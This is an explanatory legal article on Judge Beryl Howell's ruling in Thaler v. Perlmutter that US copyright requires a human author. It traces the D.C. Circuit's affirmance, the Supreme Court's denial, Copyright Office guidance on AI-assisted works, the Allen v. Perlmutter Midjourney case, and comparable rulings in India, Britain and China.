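# Judge Beryl Howell's ruling in Thaler v. Perlmutter that copyright requires a human author

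## The judge, the picture and the question the court could decide

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is a United States copyright case about a picture that its owner, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, said a machine had made on its own. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and Thaler sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter. On 18 August 2023 Beryl Howell, a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Office, holding that copyright protects only works with a human author. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), which hears appeals from her court, affirmed on 18 March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the appeals court's decision standing without endorsing it. How far the ruling reaches depends a good deal on what Thaler had told the Copyright Office before he sued.

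Howell worked on copyright long before she became a judge. After six years as a federal prosecutor in New York, she joined the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee and was its general counsel from 1997 to 2003, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Howell, Beryl Alaine*. Her former employer, Senator Patrick Leahy, recalled in *Statement Of Senator Patrick Leahy* (2010) that she worked there on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 statute that adapted copyright to the internet, and on the No Electronic Theft Act, which made some copying a crime even if the copier earned nothing from it. She then joined a digital forensics firm, and the American Law Institute's *The Hon. Beryl A. Howell* also lists work as a recording-industry lobbyist. She became a judge in December 2010, served as chief judge of her court from 2016 to 2023, and took senior status, a form of semi-retirement,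 in February 2024.

In March 2011, in *Call of the Wild*, Howell let film companies keep more than a thousand anonymous file-sharers in one suit while the companies obtained their names from internet providers. CommLawBlog's *With decision from D.C. judge, copyright trolls may have found a new...* objected that the threat of exposure would push even innocent people to settle. TorrentFreak's *RIAA Lobbyist Turned Judge Backpedals On BitTorrent Cases* and an editorial in The Washington Times (2011) criticized her past lobbying. TorrentFreak also reported that she soon put restrictions on the same plaintiffs.

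### Copyright, registration and the application

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights in a work, including the rights to copy and distribute it. In the United States, nobody has to apply for it. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, it arises as soon as an "original work of authorship" is fixed in some form, such as on canvas or in a computer file, and it belongs first to the author. A work is original if the author made it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity.

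Registration is a separate step. The claimant sends the Copyright Office a form and a copy of the work, and the Office issues a certificate if it finds the work copyrightable. American authors generally need to register before they can sue an infringer. But Howell (2023) explained in *Memorandum Opinion* that the certificate only confirms a copyright that has existed all along. If the Office correctly refuses registration because copyright doesn't cover that kind of work, there never was a copyright. The dispute over registering the picture was therefore also about whether anyone had exclusive rights in it.

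The picture is a two-dimensional artwork called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Thaler, who builds and owns AI systems, attributes it to one he calls the Creativity Machine. The copyright application gives 2012 as the year of completion, a decade before text-to-image generators reached the general public. Thaler has made the same argument in patent law, but a federal appeals court held in 2022 that he could not name an AI system as the inventor on US patents, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) recounts.

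Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, signed the copyright application on 3 November 2018. The form, included in the Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022), lists the author as "Creativity Machine" and the author's work as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". It lists Thaler as the claimant, the person to whom the copyright should belong, and gives "Ownership of the machine" as the basis for his claim. In a note to the Copyright Office, Thaler's side repeated that a computer algorithm had made the artwork autonomously and asked to register it as a work made for hire, a category in which the law treats the hiring party as the author. The D.C. Circuit's opinion, published as Justia's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), dates the filing to 19 May 2019, but the form gives that date as the "Registration Decision Date". The index to the record and Thaler's complaint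 both date the filing to November 2018.

An examiner refused the application on 12 August 2019 because the picture lacked the human authorship that a copyright claim needs. The examiner based this finding on the applicant's own description of the picture as autonomously created.

An applicant can ask for reconsideration twice, first from the registration staff and then from a three-member Review Board. Abbott's first request, in September 2019, accepted the examiner's facts. "It is correct", he wrote, that the submission "lacks traditional human authorship", because an AI had generated it autonomously. But he argued that the rule requiring a human author was unconstitutional, unsupported by statute or precedent, and bad policy. On policy, he argued that anyone in control of an AI could obtain a registration by naming themselves as the author, and that the Office knew where this picture came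 from only because Thaler had been open about it. In his view, the rule encouraged people to lie.

In its second refusal, on 30 March 2020, the Office came close to telling Thaler what he would have to add, writing that he had supplied "no evidence on sufficient creative input or intervention" by a human author. Abbott supplied none in his second request two months later. He repeated the concession about traditional human authorship word for word and made the same arguments as before.

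The Review Board, with Perlmutter as one of its three members, gave the final refusal on 14 February 2022. It took Thaler's account of the picture as true because the Office generally accepts the facts that applicants state. That left him to either produce evidence that a human had authored the work or persuade the Board to abandon what it called a century of copyright jurisprudence. The Board found that he had done neither. In a footnote, it added that it did not need to decide how much human involvement in a machine-generated work would be enough, because Thaler had not claimed any. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office* printed long extracts the following week, but its title was broader than the decision, which covered only one picture, based on Thaler's description of how it was made.

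### Why the court could not look further

Thaler sued on 2 June 2022 under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute under which federal courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. In such a suit, the judge acts, in effect, as an appeals court over the agency, reviewing whether its decision was lawful and reasonably explained given the material it had. She hears no witnesses and makes no findings of her own about how the picture was made.

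That material is the administrative record, which ran to 37 pages and consisted of the application, the picture, the three refusals and the two requests for reconsideration. Howell quoted the D.C. Circuit's rule that the reviewing court should have "neither more nor less information" than the agency had. The limit exists because finding facts is generally the agency's job, and a court can hardly call an official arbitrary for overlooking something the applicant never mentioned. The agency, likewise, can defend its decision only on the reasons it gave at the time.

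Even if Thaler had won the case, he might not have received a registration certificate. He asked Howell to order the registration, but the government replied that a court could at most send the application back to the Copyright Office for reconsideration. The Office had never examined whether the picture was original, the government said, and had too little information about how it was made to tell. For one thing, the Office did not know which existing works had been used to train the machine.

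In his complaint, Thaler repeated the account he had given the Office. He defined "AI-Generated Works" as output made without a natural person contributing as a traditional author, and included the picture among them. His account changed in the brief that his law firm filed on 10 January 2023, which is in the court file assembled as Brown Neri Smith & Khan's *Appellant's Appendix* (2024). The lawyers first called the facts undisputed. But later, when arguing a fallback theory that the machine counted as his employee, they wrote that Thaler had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work", that he controlled the AI entirely, and that it operated only at his direction. They also faulted the Office for not telling him to list himself as the author.

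The government replied to that last complaint that the defect in the application was "substantive, not clerical", because Thaler had described a work that no human being had authored. Government counsel added that, in any case, telling a machine to make a picture is different from deciding what is in it.

Howell would not consider the new account. She wrote that it directly contradicted the record and came "too late." Thaler had told the Register that the machine created the picture autonomously, had confirmed this in both requests for reconsideration, and had never tried to correct it.

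Howell stated one point a little more strongly than the papers do. She wrote that Thaler had consistently represented that he played no role in creating the picture, but Abbott wrote in both of his letters that Thaler was "also the AI's user and programmer". A sympathetic reader could find a human role in that. However, Abbott was discussing who should own any copyright, and he had conceded a few pages earlier that the work lacked traditional human authorship. He never argued that being the AI's user and programmer made Thaler the author, so the statement would be weak grounds for saying that the Office had missed such a claim.

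On appeal, Thaler spent about ten pages of his opening brief arguing that he was the author because he had made and used the Creativity Machine. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether he was right, because he had waived the argument, meaning he had lost it by not raising it in time. The judges read Howell's "too late" as a finding that Thaler had given up the argument before the Copyright Office. He had to challenge that finding in his opening brief, but he gave it only one sentence, which said in effect that Howell had misunderstood the record. The court, in the opinion on Justia, dismissed this as a "bare and conclusory assertion", too little to preserve the challenge, so he had waived that as well.

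### What was left to decide

The remaining question was whether a work that a computer system generates with no human involvement can be copyrighted. Howell answered no. The D.C. Circuit answered a closely related question, whether a machine listed as the sole author can be an author under the Copyright Act, and also said no. Neither court decided whether building the machine and setting it to work made Thaler himself the picture's author. The D.C. Circuit also left open whether the Constitution itself requires a human author.

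One could object that the case was artificial. Somebody designed the Creativity Machine, ran it and gave this output its title. The applicant supplied the word "autonomously" on the application form. The Office accepted it without looking into how the machine worked, and two courts then decided the case on that description. On this view, the judges ruled on a kind of picture, one with no person behind it, that may hardly exist outside the paperwork.

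Thaler, however, chose how to describe the picture. He gave the same description on the form, in two letters and in his complaint, and he sent the second letter after a refusal that had pointed to the lack of evidence of human authorship. This doesn't look like an oversight. Abbott had told the Office how easily an applicant could get around the rule by claiming authorship personally, and had presented Thaler's refusal to do so as honesty. Thaler wanted a decision on machine authorship, and he described the picture in a way that would force one; Howell called the framing his "by design". This seems a sufficient answer to Thaler, who could not build a test case on the absence of a human author and then supply one when the case was going badly. It is a weaker answer to everyone else who makes pictures with AI, because they had no part in choosing those facts and their own may be quite different.

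Thaler has since weakened the complaint himself. In March 2026, after the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case, he told lawyers at Mayer Brown that he had neither prompted the AI system nor altered the image afterwards. This matches the 2018 form but is hard to reconcile with the 2023 brief, in which his lawyers said he provided instructions. Howell took the brief to be claiming "prompting", among other things. The remark is a law firm's paraphrase of a conversation about fourteen years after the picture was made, and a person who builds a machine and leaves it running might still be said to direct it in a looser sense. But if Howell had considered the new facts, she would have ruled on an account of the picture that Thaler no longer gives.

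## Why Howell held that an author must be human, and how the appeals court agreed

Howell decided the case on the facts that Thaler had given the Copyright Office, and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She based this on the wording of the Copyright Act, an 1884 case about a photograph, the purpose and history of copyright, and earlier decisions on works attributed to spirits, nature and an animal. The D.C. Circuit reached the same result, mainly by reading the Act more closely.

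### The word "author"

The Copyright Act protects a work only if it is fixed in tangible form "by or under the authority of the author", so every copyrightable work needs an author. Because the Act does not define "author", Howell turned to the Merriam-Webster and Oxford dictionaries, which describe an author, such as a painter or filmmaker, as the source of intellectual or creative work. She concluded that the Act requires an originator "with the capacity for intellectual, creative, or artistic labor".

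That definition doesn't by itself exclude a machine, since anyone who thinks an AI system can do creative work could accept it. On appeal, Thaler cited an even broader one, "one that originates or creates something". Howell seems to have noticed the problem, and she went on to ask separately whether the originator had to be human. She based her answer on history and precedent.

A harder textual objection came only at the end of the case. Abbott (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, noted that the Act defines an "anonymous work" as one on whose copies "no natural person is identified as author". He argued that if Congress had meant only people who hide their names, it would have said so. Crouch (2026), in *"Anonymous Work" and the AI Author Fight*, called this a "textual puzzle" at the heart of the brief. But the definition concerns the names that appear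 on copies, and does not show that a machine can be an author. A novel published without a name still has a human author. The phrase "natural person" also makes sense for copies that name only a company, which the Act can treat as the author of its employees' work.

### The camera

Thaler argued that copyright has always expanded to cover new technology. Howell agreed, since the Act covers works in any medium "now known or later developed". But in her view, copyright had expanded only to cover human creativity exercised through new tools.

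Howell relied mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde in New York, and a lithographic company had printed 85,000 copies. The company argued that a photograph has no author because a camera merely records what is in front of it. But the trial court had found that Sarony made the picture from his "own original mental conception" by posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, arranging the light and drawing out the expression. The justices upheld his copyright on those findings, holding that the Constitution lets Congress protect photographs "so far as they are representatives of original intellectual conceptions of the author". Howell concluded that human involvement and "ultimate creative control" had been key to the decision.

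The justices also approved an English ruling from the year before, which Howell did not discuss. The owners of a London photographic firm had named themselves as authors when they registered a team portrait of Australian cricketers, but the English judges held that the author was the employee who took it. By that reasoning, owning the equipment does not make someone an author, and Thaler's application form gave ownership as the only basis for his claim.

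But a carefully staged studio portrait was an easy case. The justices expressly decided nothing about the "ordinary production of a photograph", and courts have since protected almost all photographs. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Abbott cited examples, including a ruling that a photographer can be original simply by being in the right place at the right time. He also cited a 1951 appeals decision on copies of paintings, in which the judge remarked that if bad eyesight or a clap of thunder led a copyist to produce something new, the copyist could "adopt" and copyright it. Abbott argued that if Thaler took photographs at random all day, he would be the author of every one, so the Copyright Office had no principled reason to demand more control from people who use AI.

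In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, the government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), replied that nobody in the photography cases had named the camera as the author. The startled copyist doesn't help Thaler either, because a person still notices the accident and adopts it. This is a good answer to the claim that a work needs no human author at all. But the same cases suggest that "ultimate creative control" overstates what human authors have had to show, which matters more to people who claim authorship of AI output than it did to Thaler.

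Howell also wrote that the Supreme Court had "consistently recognized" the human authorship requirement. She cited *Mazer v. Stein* (1954), where the justices spoke of the author's "tangible expression of his ideas", and *Goldstein v. California* (1973), where they repeated the 1884 definition of an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". Her claim overstates the record, because no one in those cases had proposed a non-human author. As Abbott wrote in his reply brief, judges discussing human authors will naturally use human terms.

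### Whom copyright was meant to encourage

The Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights for a limited time to "promote the progress of science and useful arts". Howell quoted James Madison, who wrote in Federalist No. 43 that in copyright the public good "fully coincides" with "the claims of individuals". She reasoned that the founders expected exclusive rights to encourage people to create. "Non-human actors need no incentivization", she wrote, so Congress did not design copyright to reach them.

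Howell connected the founding to the present Act, passed in 1976, through the 1909 Act, which let a "person" "secure copyright for his work". According to a House report, Congress meant to carry the standard for an original work of authorship into the 1976 Act "without change". Howell said the 1909 Act was "unambiguously" limited to human creators. But the word "person" is weak support for her reading, because in law it often includes companies.

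A more practical problem with the incentive argument is that copyright matters to the people who build a machine, run it and publish its output, even if it has no effect on the machine. In the petition, Abbott argued that if anyone could copy AI-generated works freely, there would be no financial reason to make or distribute them. He quoted several Supreme Court statements that rewarding authors is only a means of benefiting the public. A group of professors that included Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Lawrence Lessig supported him. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025), they warned that excluding such works from copyright threatened American creativity and economic growth.

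The D.C. Circuit, in the opinion on Justia, answered that people can still copyright works they make with AI's help, and that if the rule ever reduced the supply of original work, Congress could address it. That does not cover someone whose machine produces a work alone, which was the case Thaler brought. Still, Abbott offered no evidence that such works would become scarce. He predicted that generative AI would increase output by making creative work faster and cheaper, though he assumed that copyright would protect the results. Works that are cheaper to make also need less incentive from copyright.

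All of this bears on what Congress should want. It is weaker evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976.

### Spirits, a garden and a monkey

Howell wrote that courts had "uniformly declined" to recognize copyright in works made without human involvement, and that Thaler could cite no case protecting a work that originated with a non-human. She relied on five decisions. The Ninth Circuit's *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) concerned a religious book that a reader had copied onto computer disks. *Penguin Books USA v. New Christian Church*, decided in 2003 by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, recounted a July 2000 ruling in a similar dispute over a book called *A Course in Miracles*. *Oliver v. Saint Germain Foundation*, decided in 1941 by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, concerned a plagiarism claim against a religious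 group by the owners of *A Dweller on Two Planets*. *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) was about a garden, and *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) was about photographs that a monkey had taken of himself.

| Case | Claimed source of the work | What the court held | What it lends Howell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urantia* | Celestial beings, speaking through a psychiatric patient | The book was copyrightable, because people had selected and arranged the teachings | A statement that "some element of human creativity" was necessary |
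| *Penguin* (2000) | A "Voice" dictating to a woman, said to be Jesus | The copyright was valid, because she and two collaborators had edited her notes | Human editing as the ground for copyright |
| *Oliver* | A spirit called Phylos the Thibetan | No infringement, because the claim did not extend to style or arrangement | The spirit's messages were free to copy |
| *Kelley* | Forces of nature, following a person's planting plan | No copyright in the garden | A direct statement that authors "must be human" |
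| *Naruto* | A crested macaque | Animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act | A reading of "children" and "widow" as implying humanity |

*Urantia* and *Penguin* upheld copyrights, so the judges' reasoning supports Howell more than the outcomes do. In *Urantia*, both sides believed that celestial beings had written the book. The Ninth Circuit said it did not have to decide where the book came from, because the first people to compile and arrange the teachings could claim copyright in what they had done. Thaler had made no such claim about his picture.

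The arguments in *Penguin* were close to those in *Thaler*. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the defendant said that Christ was the author and that a deity's writings cannot be copyrighted, and the claimant replied that a human scribe still had to transcribe and edit them. The judge rejected the authorship defense in 2000, according to the Circle of Atonement, which publishes material on the book. The judge later ruled, on a different ground, that anyone could use the first edition's text.

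Of the five cases, *Kelley* supports Howell most strongly. The court stated outright that an author must be human, and it refused copyright even though a person had planned the planting, because natural forces had shaped the garden. *Naruto* is weaker support because, as Howell acknowledged, the judges decided only that the monkey had no right to sue, not whether anyone could own copyright in the photographs. None of the five cases concerned a machine. In *Urantia*, the Ninth Circuit remarked that the copyright laws "do not expressly require 'human' authorship" and that computer-generated works were controversial.

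"Uniformly" is also slightly wrong. In its 1995 decision in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona upheld the book's status as a literary work and added, "Nor is it necessary that the authorship stem from human effort." Judge Warren Urbom thought that a court could not rule on divine dictation either way without intruding on someone's faith, so he treated the book's origin as irrelevant. Quoting the sentence would have helped Thaler little, because Urbom did not find that a non-human had written the book, and on appeal the Ninth Circuit required some human creativity.

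The precedents show that when someone attributed a work to a non-human source, judges usually looked for a human contribution and protected that. It is reasonable to expect them to treat a machine the same way, but no earlier case had required them to.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of the Act

Judge Patricia Millett wrote for a unanimous panel of three, which considered the question afresh. She found seven groups of provisions in the Act that point to a human author:

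- Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so the author has to be able to own property.
- It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Where the date of death is unknown, the Act uses fixed periods of 95 or 120 years, roughly as long as a person might live.
- When an author dies, a widow, widower, children or grandchildren inherit the author's right to end earlier transfers of the copyright.
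- A transfer of ownership needs the owner's signature.
- Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile, meaning permanent home.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into a single work.
- Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who service and repair them.

If one reads "machine" for "author", Millett wrote, the Act would refer to a machine's children, widow and nationality.

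She added that no single provision sets a necessary condition for being an author. An author may have no children or domicile. Nor have authors always needed to be able to own property. In the nineteenth century, married women wrote books that qualified for copyright, although the law forbade them to own the copyright. She concluded that the Act "taken as a whole" is best read as requiring a human author.

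One could ask why an author must be human if an author needs none of the features that indicate humanity. Abbott similarly objected that Congress wrote rules for authors' deaths and heirs because most authors have been people, not because it meant to exclude anyone else. This objection has some force against the provisions on widows and children, but less against the ownership provision, because the Act gives the copyright to the author at once and a machine has no legal capacity to receive it. Millett was also looking for the best reading of an undefined word, which doesn't have to follow from any one clause.

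Millett's other main argument was historical. She inferred that when Congress used the word "author" again in the 1976 Act, it adopted a meaning that was already settled. In a 1966 report, the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the "crucial question" about computer-made works was whether a human was basically the author and the computer only "an assisting instrument". In 1973 the Office added a rule to its manual of practices that works must "owe their origin to a human agent". Congress set up an expert commission on new technology, known as CONTU, in 1974. No member suggested at its meetings that a computer could be an author, and its final report called the computer "an inert instrument".

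This is the more vulnerable part of the opinion. The 1966 report called some questions of authorship "difficult" and still "emerging", and CONTU's final report came out two years after the Act. CONTU's report also relied on the computers of its day, which it described as doing only what people directed them to do. Thaler had said the opposite about his own machine. Abbott also objected that the Supreme Court had refused in 1989 to infer a settled meaning of "employee" in the same Act from Congress's silence. These points leave room to doubt that Congress considered and answered the question in 1976, though they don't make it likely that Congress had machine authors in mind.

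Millett kept Howell's conclusion but changed much of the support for it. Like Howell, she started from the text, but she relied on the structure of the Act and warned against resting on "a sympathetic dictionary definition". She noted that machines don't respond to incentives, but only to answer Thaler's policy objection. She cited *Kelley*, *Urantia* and *Naruto* briefly, as decisions that Congress had left alone. She did not use Madison or the word "person" in the 1909 Act. She cited *Burrow-Giles* only as an example of copyright adapting to technology, without Howell's argument about the photographer's mental conception.

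The panel left the constitutional question open because the Act settled the case. Howell had used the Constitution's copyright clause as evidence of what the Act means, not as a separate limit on Congress. The difference matters because Congress can amend the Act by ordinary legislation. Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves Congress free at least to try a similar rule.

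### The petition to the Supreme Court

Abbott asked the Supreme Court to take the case on 9 October 2025. Howell had called human creativity the "sine qua non", or essential condition, of copyright. Abbott replied that the justices had used that phrase for originality in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, and argued that nothing else should count. IPWatchdog's *Thaler Tells SCOTUS Refusing Copyright to AI-Generated Works Endangers Photo Copyrights, Too* (2025) opens with this argument. Abbott also relied on *Star Athletica* (2017), in which the justices refused to consider a designer's "methods, purposes, and reasons". In his view, the Copyright Office was policing how people make pictures when it should have looked only at the picture.

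The argument from *Feist* is flawed because the test for whether the author made the work independently presupposes an author, so it can't be used to determine who or what may be one. Sauer and colleagues pointed out that the justices in *Star Athletica* were deciding when a decorative feature is separable from a useful object, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "author".

The government at first waived its right to respond and filed that brief in January 2026 only after the Court asked for one. Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, noted that the brief relied entirely on interpreting the statute and avoided incentives, which had been prominent in Howell's reasoning. The government's lawyers added that no appeals court had accepted Thaler's position. Abbott replied that courts could not have disagreed yet, because this was the first published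 refusal of its kind, and that artists and AI developers could not wait years for a disagreement to arise.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without ruling on the merits. SCOTUSblog's docket for *Thaler v. Perlmutter* records no reasons. The justices may have agreed with Millett, or they may only have thought that a picture with no claimed human author was a poor case for deciding the question.

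## How much a person must contribute to be the author of AI output

Unlike Thaler in his application, most people who make pictures with AI would say that they contributed something, and near the end of her opinion Howell turned to them. She saw "new frontiers in copyright as artists put AI in their toolbox" and named four questions that would follow:

- How much human input makes the user of an AI system an author?
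- How far does the copyright in the resulting image reach?
- How should one judge originality if the system may have learned from unknown existing works?
- How might copyright best encourage creative work that involves AI?

Howell cited an October 2022 letter in which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons asked the patent and copyright offices to set up a national commission on AI. She did not answer the questions herself, because Thaler's case was "not nearly so complex". The Copyright Office had already started to answer the first two.

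### The Copyright Office's answer

In February 2023, six months before the ruling, the Office decided whether to cancel its registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. The pictures came from Midjourney, a service that turns short written descriptions, called prompts, into images. Kashtanova had registered the book without mentioning Midjourney, and the Office opened cancellation proceedings when it found out. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in another case, describes the decision.

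Kashtanova had used trial and error and "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office concluded that this did not make Kashtanova the author of the images. It issued a new registration that covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected the images and arranged them with the text. It added that edits to individual images could also count as human authorship. Kashtanova can presumably stop someone from reprinting the pages, but not from copying a single unedited picture.

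The Office turned this approach into general guidance in March 2023. It compared prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the user says what the picture should show and the machine determines how to show it. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the machine determines the rhymes, words and structure. An applicant whose work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material must disclose it and exclude it from the claim, though a brief statement is enough.

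The U.S. Copyright Office gave a fuller account in January 2025 in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). It concluded that using AI to assist a person does not affect copyright in the result. People can own the copyright in their creative arrangement of AI-generated material, or in creative changes they make to it. If they feed in their own work, such as a drawing, they keep their rights in whatever remains perceptible in the output. George and Bjorklund (2025), in *Generative AI and the Copyright Office*, cite the Office's example of a film with AI-generated effects, which can be copyrighted even though the effects alone cannot.

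The Office wrote, however, that prompts by themselves do not provide enough control, given "current generally available technology". As an illustration, it gave an AI system a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt left open the cat's pose, its expression and the clothes under its robe, and the picture included an incongruous human hand. The example is good evidence that one long prompt left a great deal to the machine, but weaker evidence that no prompt could do better.

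The Office also denied that repeatedly revising a prompt helps a user qualify as the author. It wrote that the user is only "re-rolling" the dice and ends up accepting the machine's interpretation. A commentator in the National Law Review objected that many artists work in much this way, and cited Jackson Pollock, who let chance into his paintings. The Office had considered and rejected that comparison. Its rejection seems right for someone who discards each image and starts again, since Pollock chose his paints and moved his own arm, but less so for someone who keeps an image and works on it further.

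According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, the Office relied on Howell's ruling when it concluded that "purely AI-generated material" cannot be copyrighted. Sidley describes that material as created by entering prompts, but Howell ruled on a picture with no claimed human involvement and left open how much human input authorship requires. Her opinion therefore supports only part of the Office's position. For its view of prompts, the Office had to rely on the older rule that copyright does not protect ideas, and on its own assessment of what the technology could do.

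The comments were divided on Howell's fourth question. Some people argued that protecting AI output would lead to more creative work, and others feared that a flood of such output would discourage human creators. The Office recommended no change in the law.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

The Office wrote that judges would "provide further guidance" on specific uses of AI, as quoted in Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says*. Jason Allen is now seeking that guidance in a lawsuit in the federal trial court in Colorado. He made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with Midjourney, and it won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. In September 2022 he applied to register it, named himself as the only author and did not mention AI. But the prize had made national news, and the examiner asked him how he had made the picture.

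Allen answered that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He chose one, asked for variations on it, and picked the version he found acceptable. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He said only that his prompts covered the subject, tone, colors, composition and period style. He would not disclose their wording, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick.

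The Office offered to register what Allen had added himself if he excluded the underlying Midjourney image from his claim. He declined, and the Office issued its final refusal in September 2023, a few weeks after Howell's ruling. Allen sued a year later. In April 2025 he hired Thaler's lawyer, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The lawyer had argued for Thaler that a work needs no human author, whereas Allen claimed to be the human author of his work.

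Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. He argues that he conceived the scene and refined it until the picture matched, much as Sarony conceived his portrait of Oscar Wilde. In his view, using a machine to carry out the idea does not change who the author is. He admits that chance played a part, but photographers often benefit from luck and still get a copyright. He says in his court filings that he spent more than 100 hours on the work, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

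In its reply of 16 January 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office conceded that an author may use machines. It objected that Allen had supplied ideas, while Midjourney had supplied the expression, the particular form those ideas took. The hours he spent did not matter, because copyright does not reward effort as such.

The government's lawyers supported this with cases about people who had others do the work. In one, a woman told programmers what her employer's software should do, but she was not an author of the software. In another, a builder gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, but he was not an author of them either. But a man who had a printing firm assemble a map from his detailed directions could be its author, because the printers only transcribed what he gave them. So Allen needs to show that Midjourney was more like the printers than the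 programmers.

Some evidence in the record weakens his case. One prompt asked for a happy white bunny with low ears, and Midjourney returned four quite different bunnies, several with their ears up and at least one that looked unhappy. Another prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve different pitchers. Midjourney warned users in its instructions that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and that the system would randomize anything they left out. The Office argued that if the same words lead to such different pictures, the person who wrote them did not decide what the picture would look like.

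On luck, the government's lawyers replied that a photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the frame. They cited a ruling that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church did not extend to the pose, the clothes or the church. In the government's view, people may adopt their own accidents but not expression that came from elsewhere. Allen had acknowledged that picking a shell off a beach may not make someone its owner.

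In the cases about programmers and builders, however, the judges were choosing between two people, and someone got the copyright. If Allen is not the author of the Midjourney image, nobody is. The garden case that Howell cited shows that a work can have no author even when a person planned it, but it does not make a prompt equivalent to a commission. Allen can also point out that almost any snapshot gets some protection, however little thought went into it, while the Office gives none to an unedited image that took 624 prompts. The Office's best answer is that even a careless photographer chooses where to point the camera and when to press the button, and the picture follows from those choices.

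The decision may be narrower than either side would like. As in Thaler's case, the judge is reviewing an administrative record, and this record lacks the prompts. The government's lawyers argued that he should defer to the Office's factual findings. If he does, he could uphold the refusal without deciding for himself how much control Allen had. They also said that if Allen wins, the most he can get is a new review of his application.

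They also set aside newer AI models, released since early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. The record contained no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney handled the last one. With the newer models, a user can keep most of a picture and change one part of it, which weakens the comparison with rolling dice. Under the Office's own reasoning, its view of prompts may therefore already be out of date for many users. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law.

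### The same picture in India, and other foreign answers

Thaler also applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" in India. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August, rejected his application but addressed the question that the American judges had avoided, identifying him as the person who had caused the picture to be created.

Thaler gave a fuller account of how the picture was made in India than he had in his American application. He said he had trained the system on his own photographs and on selected thesaurus entries and English sentences, and had written short descriptions to link the images with the words. He said the system then varied its own internal activity, reinforced the patterns that emerged and turned one of them into the picture, with no text prompt or human intervention at that stage. In both accounts the machine produced the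 final image alone, but the Indian one includes a good deal of human preparation that was never before Howell. He also named a different machine in India, DABUS, instead of the Creativity Machine named on the American form.

Indian law defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the ...". The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, wrote that owning or designing a computer does not make someone the author of everything it produces, and that the person must have a link to the particular work. He wrote that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work" and found a link in the photographs, the selected texts, the descriptions and the fact that Thaler had started the process.

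Pandit also found the picture original because its composition was not fixed in advance and nobody had shown that it copied an identified earlier work. This finding bears on Howell's third question, about unknown training data, but originality was easy to assess if the training photographs were Thaler's own. It would be harder to assess for a model trained on millions of other people's pictures.

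At a hearing in June 2026, the Indian Copyright Office offered to let Thaler name himself as the author, which would apparently have secured his registration. He would agree only if the register also recognized DABUS as the generator, so Pandit rejected the application but left him free to file a new one. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *India Copyrght Office rules Thaler, not AI, can be author* (2026) commented that he had "fared much better" in India than in the United States. That is true, largely because India has a rule on computer-generated works and the United States has no equivalent. The US Copyright Office would probably ask whether his photographs were still perceptible in the picture, and by his own account the picture did not reproduce any of them.

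The British rule on computer-generated works resembles the Indian one and gives 50 years of protection. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government favored abolishing the rule unless evidence emerged that it was beneficial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World still described it as part of the UK's copyright statute in August 2026.

Courts in China and the Czech Republic had no such rule to apply. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that Li was the author of a picture of a young woman that he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judges reasoned that Li's choice and adjustment of prompts and settings reflected his own aesthetic judgment. They awarded him 500 yuan because Liu had used the picture online without permission. The ruling contradicts the US Copyright Office more directly than the Indian order does, since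 the judges based authorship on the prompting itself.

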